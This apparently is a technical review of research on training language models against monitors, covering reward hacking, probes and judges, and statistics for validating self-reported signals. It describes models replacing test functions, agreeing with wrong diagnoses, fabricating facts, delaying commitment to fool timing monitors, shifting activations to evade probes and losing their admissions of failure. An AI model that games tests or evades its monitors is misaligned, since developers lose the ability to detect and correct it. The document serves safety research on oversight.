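The training method compares several responses to the same problem and makes every token in the below-average ones less likely. An honest admission appears only in a failed response, so training makes the admission less likely along with the bad arithmetic. Feng and colleagues found this pressure against admissions in all 517 groups of responses where it could arise. When they shielded admissions from it in a small pilot with three pairs of runs, the rate of admission rose by 0.19 on average.

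Training made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate of admitting failure unstable more than it lowered it. Across 20 runs of the same training, the final rate ranged from 26% to 90%, while the share of problems the model solved stayed between 34% and 49%. The average admission rate fell only from 68% to 63%, and half the runs ended above the starting rate. Shielding the reports did not reliably reduce the spread in admission rates, so the adverse pressure cannot be its main cause.

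A control experiment suggests a better explanation, which is that behaviour drifts with small random differences when training leaves it unspecified. The researchers taught the model to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, and after reinforcement learning its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end. A developer who leaves a signal out of the reward may therefore lose it by accident, which is a good reason to keep rewarding its accuracy.

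In the researchers' coding experiments, direct reward could strengthen or restore reporting only while some sampled responses still contained a report, because otherwise there was nothing to reward. Another option is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed responses. This cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.19 to 0.09 in the small model and from 0.28 to 0.09 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The small model then solved fewer problems, while the larger one solved slightly more.

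### Penalties from probes and judges

The best evidence on punishing what a signal reports comes from experiments with outside monitors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments where it learned to reward hack without encouragement in the prompt. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that tested its solution. In the medical one, it earned half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, the reward for writing short biographies counted detail double, and the model learned to invent facts.

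Every experiment used ten random seeds, and there were two kinds of monitor. One was a probe trained on examples of deception, sycophancy or hallucination from other sources. The other was a judge, a much larger model given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. Training subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor raised an alarm.

In the coding environment, most runs with either monitor still ended in hacking. Against the judge, the model's hacks increasingly came with features the judge tended to misread. Against the probe, the model first converged on hacks the probe had never detected. Later its activations also shifted, so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues measured this drift by running the probe on the same response twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's.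 The model had no access to the probe or its score, so a change in reward was enough to cause the shift.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Two judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, scored almost the same on a test set of coding responses, with about 85% accuracy and 67% recall. Yet the model trained against GLM solved 19.4% of test problems with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% for the one trained against Qwen. More capable judges generally worked better, but letting the judge reason first improved results with Qwen and worsened them with GLM.

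Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. A model cannot learn to exploit such errors because they follow no pattern. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

### When hacking pays

Part of this can be predicted from the rewards. In the coding environment, the model earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and an alarm costs 3 points. Let $r$ be the monitor's recall, $f$ its false positive rate, and $s$ the share of problems that the model solves when it tries. The average rewards are

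$$\text{hacking} = 3.5 - 3r, \qquad \text{trying} = 0.5 + 3s - 3f$$

The model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking began to rise sharply. At that solve rate, with a simulated monitor that is 90% accurate (90% recall and a 10% false positive rate), hacking earns an average reward of 0.8 and trying earns 1.25. If the false positive rate stays at 10%, hacking earns more than trying when $3.5 - 3r > 1.25$, which means the recall $r$ is below 75%.

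The same sum for the other monitors, using their recall and false positive rates on test data from before training, gives:

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

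Both real monitors were below break-even before the model had learned to evade them. Comparing them with the 90% simulated monitor is therefore unfair, because that monitor had much higher recall as well as random errors. The 70% simulated monitor is a fairer comparison. It gave the model more reason to hack than the judge did, and slightly more than the probe did, yet it suppressed hacking at least as well as either. This supports the researchers' view that unpredictable errors do less harm, but only weakly, because both real monitors mostly failed to suppress hacking.

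If the penalty is $w$ times the reward for a correct solution, hacking pays whenever

$$r < f + \frac{1-s}{w}$$

Doubling the penalty lowers the break-even recall from 75% to about 43%. Halving the penalty raises it above 100%, so even a perfect monitor could not make hacking unprofitable. In the experiments, light penalties failed to reduce hacking. The formula also explains why easier problems help. If a model solved 60% of them, the break-even recall would be only 50%. Without any monitor, 60% of runs on an easier set ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hard problems.

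The calculation assumes that recall stays constant, but it usually doesn't. On the first three seeds trained against the Qwen judge, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. A developer has to keep recall above the threshold throughout training.

A large penalty can also make false positives discourage a model from attempting problems. A model that submits a trivial program earns 0.5 if the monitor doesn't flag it, so trying is worthwhile only if $s > wf$, where $s$ is the share of problems the model solves, $w$ is the penalty weight and $f$ is the false positive rate. With double weight and a 10% false positive rate, a model that solves 20% of problems gains nothing by trying. Wong and colleagues saw models stop trying in 40% of runs that combined double weight with a penalty proportional to the probe's score. The models instead produced short or meaningless responses that avoided the penalty.

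Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more but also brought more evasion, though the link to evasion was weaker. The size of the monitor's penalties relative to the rest of the reward, measured early in training, had a correlation of −0.65 with hacking and −0.24 with the probe's drift (a more negative drift means more evasion).

This damage can go unnoticed, though. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never hacked. The probe flagged about 60% of its responses at first, all of them false alarms, and almost none by the end. A developer would have seen an honest model and fewer false alarms. But Wong and colleagues tested the probe on saved examples of hacking before and after the run, and found that its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. Training on false alarms alone had changed the model's activations so much that the probe would have missed about half of any later hacks.

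### Dropping flagged samples

Developers can also screen responses, dropping flagged ones from training instead of penalising them. A penalty makes flagged responses score worse than unflagged ones, and the model learns from that difference. Screening removes flagged responses from the comparison, so training doesn't directly teach the model to avoid the monitor.

With probes, screening completely prevented drift but not hacking, because any hack the probe missed still earned full reward. With judges, screening worked no better than a penalty.

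Even when the researchers used the true labels to drop every successful hack, hacking still took over in four of ten seeds. Their definition of a successful hack left out responses that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, as well as failed attempts to replace it. Those responses stayed in the training data, so the model kept trying to replace the test function without ever losing reward for it. A screen should therefore cover attempts as well as successes, even if this raises the false positive rate.

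Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two environments by making the monitors more sensitive, replacing hard problems with easier ones, and using either a stronger judge or a screened probe. In the medical environment, both monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. That probe caught 68% of fabrications in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

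### Low scores that prove nothing

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested whether a falling monitor score during training indicates success. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems where the reward depended on one visible test, so the model could cheat by writing code that returned only that test's answer. Held-out tests, which did not affect the reward, showed whether a solution really worked.

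They began with four monitors and kept the three that passed a test on saved responses. One was a probe, with an AUROC of 0.775. The other two, at 0.751 and 0.732, measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, since a model can cheat immediately but usually has to work to find a real solution. The pass mark was only 0.65, and none of the three was a strong monitor. They then used each as a penalty in three training runs.

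For the two timing monitors, the final median score was zero in all six runs, even though the share of responses that cheated ranged from 9% to 94%. In the runs that still cheated heavily, the model had learned to delay committing to its answer until after the part the monitor measured. The average score was also a poor guide to cheating. For one of the two monitors, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the others.

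Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their penalty made a low score easy to reach. It compared each response with others to the same problem, so a model that always committed late received no penalty. Three runs per monitor are also too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that runs with the same reading can behave very differently. Only the held-out tests distinguished those runs.

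The probe failed because it was read at a different position during training from the one where the researchers had validated it. They had validated it on activations at the end of the model's code, but the training software first added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, with the answer "Yes", and read the probe after that. From the first recorded step, the score at this position was about one billionth, which would have looked perfect to a developer who checked only the score. The model was effectively training without a monitor, and it cheated on 95–97% of responses in all three runs.

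### A penalty that worked

Training against a monitor doesn't always fail. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal states of Qwen3-8B while it wrote code under a prompt that permitted shortcuts. A passing solution earned 1 point, and training subtracted the probe's score (0 to 1) times a weight. They also tested a probe that read the model's activations after a question about its truthfulness. They had trained this probe on activations at that same position, so it did not have the fault that Zhou and Tao found.

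| Penalty weight | Reward for a fully detected cheat | Cheating among passes, probe on code | Cheating among passes, probe after question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 39% |
| 2 | −1 | 2% | 16% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 4% |

Without a penalty, cheating made up 82–85% of passes in these settings. The runs with a weight of 2 used a slightly different set of problems, but the pattern fits the payoffs. An honest failure earns nothing, so at a weight of 0.5 a cheat earns more than an honest failure even when the probe fully detects it. At a weight of 1, a cheat earns more unless the probe fully detects it. In the first 120 steps, which the table covers, the penalty worked well only where a detected cheat earned clearly less than an honest failure. When training at a weight of 1 continued to 360 steps, cheating fell to zero with the probe on code but still made up 51%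 of passes with the probe after the question.

At weights of 2 and 10, honest passes rose from at most 8% of attempts to between 27% and 32%, and the probe on code still detected the remaining cheating. This result is much better than the one Wong and colleagues got with their ordinary probe. A likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on the same model's shortcuts in the same kind of task. When Wong and colleagues did something similar, their probe also suppressed hacking, although the activations still drifted on seeds not used to train it. Jiang and colleagues also labelled shortcut attempts whether or not they succeeded. Probes trained only on successful cheats often scored failed attempts lower than honest work.

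Their runs lasted 120 to 360 steps, and they caution that longer training or a stronger model might produce evasion. They did see evasion when the signal in the reward was a simple classifier that scored the words in the code. Within 240 steps, the classifier's AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating returned to 46% of passes. A probe that was not used in that run's training still flagged 96% of the cheats.

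### Do these results apply to a model's own signals?

All the penalties in these experiments came from outside probes and judges. None of the researchers trained a model to raise a flag or confess and then cut its reward for doing so. Applying the results to self-emitted signals is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse outcomes.

A model can probably learn to stop flagging its own cheating more easily than it can learn to fool a judge. To fool a judge, it has to find a form of cheating that the judge misreads, whereas suppressing its own flag only requires making one token or tool call less likely, and reinforcement learning changes such probabilities directly. The probe results are the closest comparison, because a probe depends on the model's own activations, and training on the reward alone shifted those activations.

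A very reliable flag offers some protection, since training can reward an unflagged cheat only after the model produces one. But large batches weaken this protection. If a model flags 99% of its cheats and a batch contains 256 cheats, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is about 92%. An unflagged cheat earns more reward than the flagged ones, so the next update makes the model slightly less likely to flag.

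On the other hand, a flag with high recall may stop the cheating before the model learns not to flag it, as the strong penalties in Jiang and colleagues' study apparently did. The reporting tool described earlier caught an estimated 89% of GPT-4.1's successful attacks and about 58% of GPT-4.1 mini's. Only the first figure would be above the 75% threshold in Wong and colleagues' example. That threshold depends on the rewards and the difficulty of the tasks, so these figures show only that the outcome could differ between two models with the same training.

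A developer can also keep training a self-emitted signal for accuracy while the rest of the model changes, whereas the monitors in these studies stayed fixed. The results provide little evidence about confessions used as Barak and colleagues intend, because in their setup an admission does not reduce the model's task reward.

A developer can replace an outside judge that a model has learned to evade. But if the model learns to suppress its own reports, the developer may lose whatever information those reports drew on and have no quick way to get it back. This difference makes caution sensible even though nobody has run the direct experiment.

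### Working rules

Developers should not use a signal to penalise the behaviour it reports if they mean to rely on that signal after training. This applies to flags, confessions and stated confidence, and the researchers who built the observer give the same advice about its reports. But it is probably worth continuing to reward these signals for accuracy, because they can drift without training. The accuracy reward should apply only to the signal's tokens, and the task reward should exclude them. The easiest way to do this is to ask for the report in a separate exchange after the answer.

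To punish misconduct, a developer should check the behaviour directly where possible, for example with held-out tests. If only a monitor is available, the developer can use the payoff formula to calculate the recall it needs from the model's current solve rate and the monitor's current false positive rate. If the monitor's recall is too low, making the problems easier may be safer than increasing the penalty, because a larger penalty also increases the pressure to evade the monitor.

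Screening suits probes that the developer wants to keep using, since it avoided the drift that penalties caused. It needs a low alarm threshold and labels that include failed attempts. For judges, the evidence favours a penalty from a more capable judge. Screening on a model's own flag looks riskier than screening on a probe. It would remove the cheats that the model reported and reward the ones it didn't, so the remaining cheats would all train the model to cheat without flagging it.

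During training, the developer has to measure the behaviour separately from the monitor's score. A score that is zero from the first step probably means the monitor isn't working, and one that falls later could mean either less misconduct or more evasion. Regularly testing the monitor on a fixed set of known bad cases shows whether its recall has fallen. Such tests revealed the drop to 48% in the run with no visible hacking.

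It also helps to keep a second monitor out of training, preferably one of a different kind. After the model learned to fool the Qwen judge, the accuracy of three other judges it had never trained against also fell by 30% to 34%. But the probe that Jiang and colleagues kept out of training still caught nearly all the cheats that the word-based classifier missed.

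## Testing whether the signal is still faithful

Keeping a signal out of the reward removes one reason for it to fail, but the signal may never have worked outside its training data, and later training can accidentally damage it. To test for both problems, a developer can compare the signal with the outside check on fresh cases, add kinds of failure that the training left out, and compare what the model states with what a probe reads inside it, then repeat all three tests after every later round of training. The developer should write down the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable false positive rate before starting, because a poor result is easy to explain away afterwards.

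### Fresh cases

The developer takes a random sample of recent runs, applies the outside check to all of them, and counts how often the signal agrees with it. The sample has to include runs that raised no warning, because those include any problems the signal missed. If the developer checks only flagged runs, they learn how many warnings were correct but not what share of the problems the signal caught.

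When the signal and the outside check disagree, the signal may be right, so someone has to read those cases. Lee and colleagues' monitors missed many attacks that the flag caught, and a developer who took a monitor's verdict as the truth would have counted those catches as false alarms. When the signal and the check miss the same runs, the signal's measured recall is too high. Planted bad cases help because the developer already knows which runs are bad, although a model may recognise planted misconduct more easily than the natural kind.

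Fresh cases also have to vary as much as real use does. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in English and in African languages. The models' stated confidence was about as well calibrated as their token probabilities in English, but clearly worse in the African languages, where its expected calibration error was 0.561, against 0.429 for token probabilities. A developer who tested only in English would have seen little difference between the two signals.

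A poorly calibrated signal can still be worth keeping. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to accuracy cut the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. Such a curve can correct the confidence values, but it can't fix a signal that does a poor job of ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

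The developer should also record when a flag appears, because the probes for repetition loops often fired too late despite having nearly perfect AUROC.

### How many bad cases are enough

Suppose that a signal catches 36 of 40 known bad cases. Its measured recall is 90%, but another 40 cases would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true recalls that fit the result. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured recall, $n$ the number of bad cases, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

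$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 36 out of 40, this gives 0.865 ± 0.095, or about 77% to 96%. The signal may therefore miss anywhere from one bad case in 25 to almost one in four. The simpler textbook formula gives 81% to 99%, which is too optimistic when recall is this close to 100%.

A developer who requires 80% recall therefore cannot rely on this result, even though the best estimate is well above 80%. Catching 360 of 400 would narrow the interval to 87–93%. Even catching 40 of 40 would put the lower end at only about 91%. The reward-hacking test in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* had 20 bad steps, and a signal that caught 18 of them would have an interval of 70–97%.

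The formula assumes the cases are independent. Forty bad runs from ten prompts, four from each, contain less information than forty from different prompts, so the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

Bad runs are also hard to find. If one run in a thousand is bad, a random sample needs about 40,000 runs to include 40 bad ones. At the invented price of 4 cents per check used earlier, checking them all would cost 1,600 dollars, nearly as much as the 2,000 dollars for labelling and training. The false positive rate is much easier to measure because good runs are plentiful.

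Using the same cases before and after a round of training makes the comparison more sensitive, because the difficulty stays constant. But 40 cases are still few. If the signal misses five cases it used to catch and catches none it used to miss, recall falls from 36 to 31 out of 40, and a standard test for paired results (the exact McNemar test) gives a p-value of 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. That result doesn't justify keeping the signal, because the developer needs evidence that it works, and the lower end of the recall interval has fallen from 77% to 62%.

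Saved transcripts work better for testing an observer, which can answer questions about any conversation, than for testing a flag, which the agent can raise only after misbehaving again. Software can instead measure how likely the model is to call the reporting tool at the relevant point in a saved run, but after much training the model may no longer do anything like what it did in that run.

### Failures that the training left out

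A signal can do well on new cases only because they resemble its training data. To check for this, the developer has to leave an entire kind of failure, such as data theft, out of training and test the signal on it.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, ran a similar test on probes that read a frozen 4-billion-parameter model while it processed records of agents' work. They used six benchmarks and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs. Their best probe scored 86.2 out of 100 when the training data included examples from all six benchmarks. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it, the average score fell to 65.7, still slightly better than the 61.1 scored by the best existing guard model (a separate model trained to label content safe or unsafe).

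The average hides large differences between benchmarks. On one, the score fell only from 97.0 to 89.4, while on another it fell from 86.5 to 48.3. The benchmarks also differ in their formats and in their definitions of "unsafe", so unfamiliar failures may not explain the whole drop. But a deployed signal will be used on new formats too, and a developer who had held out only the first benchmark would have badly underestimated how far the score could fall.

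The same study suggests why a signal that works for one kind of harm may not work for another. Jiao and Anderson compared harmful content, which is visible in the text, with unsafe tool use, where each message looks harmless but an action doesn't fit its context. The models' activation patterns for the two were almost unrelated, and a readout fitted to one was less accurate on the other.

A signal that fails on a new kind of harm may still be reliable on the kinds it has passed. The developer can keep it for those and use an external check for the rest. The obvious fix is to add the new kind to the training data, but the developer then has to find another kind to hold out in order to test the signal on unfamiliar harms.

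### What the model states and what a probe reads

When a signal misses a bad case, either the model's activations contained no usable sign of the problem, or they contained one that the model failed to express. A probe helps to tell which happened.

Jiao and Anderson found an example of the second in three guard models. They used 180 pairs of agent records. The records in each pair had the same messages and final action, and differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. In one pair, the agent was about to log in to a user's Twitter account. The safe version of the tool labelled and explained its two inputs, the username and the password. The unsafe version called them "u" and "p" and explained neither, so the agent could more easily have put the password in the wrong place.

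A guard that detected the difference should score the unsafe record higher. The guards' outputs did this no more often than chance, but a readout of their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. In a general-purpose model, the readout ranked 98% of pairs correctly when the researchers edited a tool that the agent used, but only 54% when they made the same edit to a tool that it never used, so the readout was not simply detecting a badly written description.

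The researchers fitted the readout to this exact contrast using labelled pairs, so the result shows only that the information was present. It doesn't show that the guards judged the records unsafe without reporting it, since a guard might register a vague description without treating it as a danger. The guards are also external monitors, so this is only indirect evidence about a model's reports on itself.

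Stated confidence has a similar gap. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 public models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they compared the rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, which would account for less than 2% of the variation. When they compared averages for whole tasks and models, the correlation was 0.48. A developer who looked only at averages would greatly overestimate how well the signal picks out individual bad answers.

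Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised the models' stated confidence while weakening its link to the option probabilities. Asking the models to report their internal probabilities didn't significantly help. A developer should therefore test a signal under several wordings, including ones that match the tone of real users.

Option probabilities are often badly calibrated, so the low correlation does not show which signal is wrong. The models were also ordinary releases, and the Gemma experiment showed that training on good labels can greatly improve stated confidence. Even an untrained rating can be useful. When Zhang and colleagues weighted 16 sampled answers from GPT-4.1 nano by the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 73.1% under a simple majority vote to 78.3%.

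Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the source of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They used linear probes, each of which measures how far the activations lie along one direction. One probe predicted how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80, and another predicted the model's stated confidence. The cosine of the angle between two probes' directions is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For these two probes it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the model seems to represent its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state.

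Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a low cosine shows only that the two probes are no more alike than unrelated ones would be. That is still surprising for two quantities that ought to be the same. An intervention adds evidence that the two are separate. Adding the confidence direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%.

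The result also depended on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar asked only for a confidence rating, the directions for accuracy and confidence were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26, but the cosine fell as low as −0.63 when they asked for a solution as well. They attribute the drop to interference from reasoning, but they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Whatever the cause, a signal that passes a test under one prompt may fail under another, so the test should use the deployment prompt.

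They also used the probe to correct the stated confidence, which cut Llama's calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points. But the method averages 50 generated ratings per question, so it again requires the extra computation of repeated sampling. A developer with access to the activations would do better to use the probe's estimate directly.

Fine-tuning can also repair the link between a model's internal information and its stated confidence. Before calibration training, the Llama model in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gave high confidence to many wrong answers as well as correct ones. After training, it gave low confidence to many of those errors. The main change seemed to be in how the last layers turned the activations into a stated confidence. If so, later training could undo that change while leaving the underlying information intact, a fault that a probe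 would reveal.

If only the probe detects the bad cases, the developer can retrain the signal, perhaps on the probe's scores, as Xi and colleagues did. If neither detects them, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the developer needs an external check. If only the signal detects them, the probe is probably reading the wrong layer or position.

The probe also needs testing. It should fail when the developer shuffles its labels, as the control copy of Gemma did. The developer should validate it at the position where it will run, which would have exposed Zhou and Tao's misread probe. The developer also needs to refit it after the model changes, or a stale probe may make the signal look broken.

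### Whether old labels go stale

Later training changes a model's behaviour, but the labels used to train its signal still describe the old behaviour. A model that had only memorised those labels would keep describing its old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and multiple-choice questions with an inserted hint, such as "Hint: A". They recorded the model's answer with and without the hint, then trained it to predict how its answer would change if they removed the hint. A typical label was that the answer would change to B. They never updated the labels. Training minimised

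$$L = L_{\text{explanations}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{behaviour}}$$

where the first term measures errors in predicting the labels and the second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises the model for moving away from its original answers. The penalty reduced the drift in behaviour but didn't stop it. On some questions the old label was therefore no longer true of the model.

Those questions are the real test, because the model's explanation cannot match both its training label and its current behaviour. In 79% of these conflicts, the explanation matched the current behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that might flatter the user, and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request if the user had a different role. Across all the hint questions, the explanations correctly described the current model 88% of the time and the original model 78.5% of the time, even though every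 training label came from the original. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

Another experiment tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on labels that described the changed model, also reached only 78.5%, so the changed model did have an advantage in explaining itself.

They also copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. Changes that shifted one tended to shift the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.20 before training. The model seems to have learned to explain its answers using some of the same computation that produces them, which would account for the explanations staying faithful.

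Coupling also extended to behaviour that no label had described. The researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions, such as which category an invented classification scheme gives to an invented crystal, without training it to explain them. The model correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint on 90.5% of these questions and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A copy not trained on the nonsense questions predicted this model's answers no better than chance. In four more runs, the researchers mixed the explanation training with ordinary training data, including real chats, unusually warm replies and direct refusals. In all four, the explanations fitted the changed model better than the original model.

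### What coupling depends on

The effect reversed when the researchers removed the penalty on changes in behaviour. The model drifted much further and explained its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. The researchers suggest that the labels have to stay mostly true of the model throughout training. They tested this by regenerating the labels at every step so that a chosen share matched the current behaviour. Coupling appeared when that share was 70% or more, while at 60% or less the explanations became inaccurate altogether.

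The 70% figure is not a reliable safety limit. It comes from an experiment that used training steps five times the usual size, because wrong labels did little damage at the usual size. In another experiment, all the labels came from a Llama model whose behaviour matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Larger training steps also made the model drift further from its labels but strengthened the coupling, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account of when coupling occurs is incomplete.

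The training method also matters. A LoRA adapter's rank limits how complex a change it can make, and on Qwen3-8B, coupling appeared only at rank 96 and above. The observer for Qwen3.6-27B is a rank-32 adapter. It still worked on the assistant that its own training had changed, but it may work less well after larger changes.

The most important limit of Guo and colleagues' experiment for a developer is that they always ran the explanation training alongside the other training, so they never changed the model after the explanation training was finished. Feng and colleagues did train their small model further after teaching it to admit failure, and the rate at which it did so became unstable. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but together they suggest mixing some of the old signal training into every later round.

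Each model in the coupling study also learned to explain only one narrow kind of influence, and none had an incentive to hide it. Nobody knows whether coupling would persist in a model that had learned to deceive. If a behaviour hardly ever varies, as when a model refuses almost every harmful request, nearly all the labels are the same and the model can learn to repeat the usual answer.

Old labels can remain useful after a model changes, so the developer may not have to replace all of them after each update. But the test still needs new labels, because scoring the updated model against the old ones would penalise it for describing itself correctly. In the hint experiment, this would have made the explanations score almost ten points too low.

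### When to withdraw a signal

Withdrawing a signal means the developer stops treating its absence as evidence that a run is clean. A flag with 50% recall and few false alarms is still worth following up, but a run without a flag needs an external check.

The developer should withdraw a signal if the lower end of its recall interval falls below the preset minimum, or if false alarms take more work than the organisation can spare. The developer should also withdraw a score that ranks cases no better than a trivial rule, such as flagging the longest runs, or a confidence score that has become nearly the same for every answer. Zhang and colleagues advise against using such confidence scores for fine-grained decisions.

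After a large update to the model, the safest course is to restore the external check until the signal passes its tests again. If the signal fails and the developer retrains the model, the next test needs new cases, because the model may have learned the old ones.

The tests so far cover some conditions much better than others:

| Condition | Signal | Did it hold? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Reporting tool | Yes, in 15 environments unlike the training data | Lee and colleagues |
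| New tasks | Answers about hidden objectives | Yes, F1 of 0.98 on agent tasks after training on school questions | Li and colleagues |
| New tasks | Observer | Yes, mean AUROC of 0.907 on five tests | *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* |
| New tasks | Stated confidence | Weakly, AUROC of 0.616 on exam questions after training on trivia | Cacioli |
| Further training | Explanations of hints | Yes, when both kinds of training ran together and a penalty limited drift | Guo and colleagues |
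| Further training | Admissions of failure | Unreliably, with final rates from 26% to 90% | Feng and colleagues |
| Further training | Observer | Not tested beyond the drift that its own training caused | *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* |
| Other models, each trained separately | Explanations of hints | Yes, in four more models | Guo and colleagues |
| Other models, each trained separately | Reporting tool | Partly, with an estimated 58% to 89% of successful attacks reported | Lee and colleagues |
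| Unseen failure types | Reporting tool | Yes, for misconduct without instructions, in one family of scenarios | Lee and colleagues |
| Unseen failure types | Introspection adapter | Unreliably, with accuracy from 0% to 100% across seven behaviours | Kutsyk and Zieliński |
| Unseen failure types | Probe on a frozen model, for comparison | Partly, macro-F1 of 65.7 instead of 86.2 on benchmarks left out of training | Jiao and Anderson |

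## Dividing a fixed budget between cheap signals and expensive checks

A signal that has passed its tests still misses some bad runs, so a developer who relies on one usually keeps some external checking. Typically, the signal covers every run, and a more expensive check examines the runs it flags and a random sample of the rest. That check may be a large model or a person, and the budget covers only a limited number of reviews a day.

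Suppose an agent does 100,000 runs a day, and 100 of them are bad. The signal has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the developer can pay for 1,500 reviews a day. Assume for now that reviews are always correct.

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |

Only 7.4% of the flagged runs are bad, so reviewers read about 12 good runs for every bad one. After reading all the flagged runs, they have 421 reviews left for random audits of the other 98,921 runs.

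### How the number of reviews sets the threshold

If the signal is a score, the developer can raise or lower the threshold until the number of flags fits the number of reviews. Nearly all runs are good, so the highest false positive rate the reviewers can handle is roughly the number of reviews divided by the number of runs, here 1.5%. (The exact figure is 1.42%, because reviewing the bad runs also takes up some of the budget.)

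The recall then depends on how well the signal ranks the runs. Suppose the scores of good and bad runs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the example's 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate. If every review goes to a flagged run, 500 reviews a day catch about 70% of bad runs, and 1,500 catch about 84%. Tripling the number of reviews therefore catches only 13 more bad runs a day.

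Research benchmarks often allow far more false alarms than this. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also treat review capacity as a fixed limit and look for the highest recall within it, but they set the limit at a false positive rate of 10%. In the example, that rate would produce 9,990 false alarms a day, more than six times what the reviewers can read. They warn that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, because no list of forbidden behaviour is complete and real attackers can invent new methods.

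A threshold chosen on past runs may also produce more false alarms on new ones, simply by chance. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, correct for this with a method called conformal risk control. Their CRC Monitor reads a safety score at each step of a model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. To choose $\lambda$, the developer runs the monitor on $n$ outputs known to be safe, counts the false alarms $k(\lambda)$, and takes the highest threshold for which

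$$\frac{k(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the false alarm rate that the developer will tolerate. With 1,000 safe outputs and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold may cause at most 9 false alarms among them. With fewer than 99 safe outputs, even a threshold that causes no false alarms fails the condition.

This keeps the false alarm rate within the tolerance on average across the sets of safe outputs the developer might have collected, but the rate may exceed the tolerance for a particular set. A stricter version keeps the rate within the tolerance for a chosen share of those sets. At 95% confidence, its formula would allow only 3 false alarms among the 1,000 outputs, so the developer has to accept lower recall. Both versions assume that new outputs resemble the old ones, and neither guarantees how many bad outputs the monitor will catch. Schirmer and colleagues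 can also limit missed detections, but they need known bad outputs to do so.

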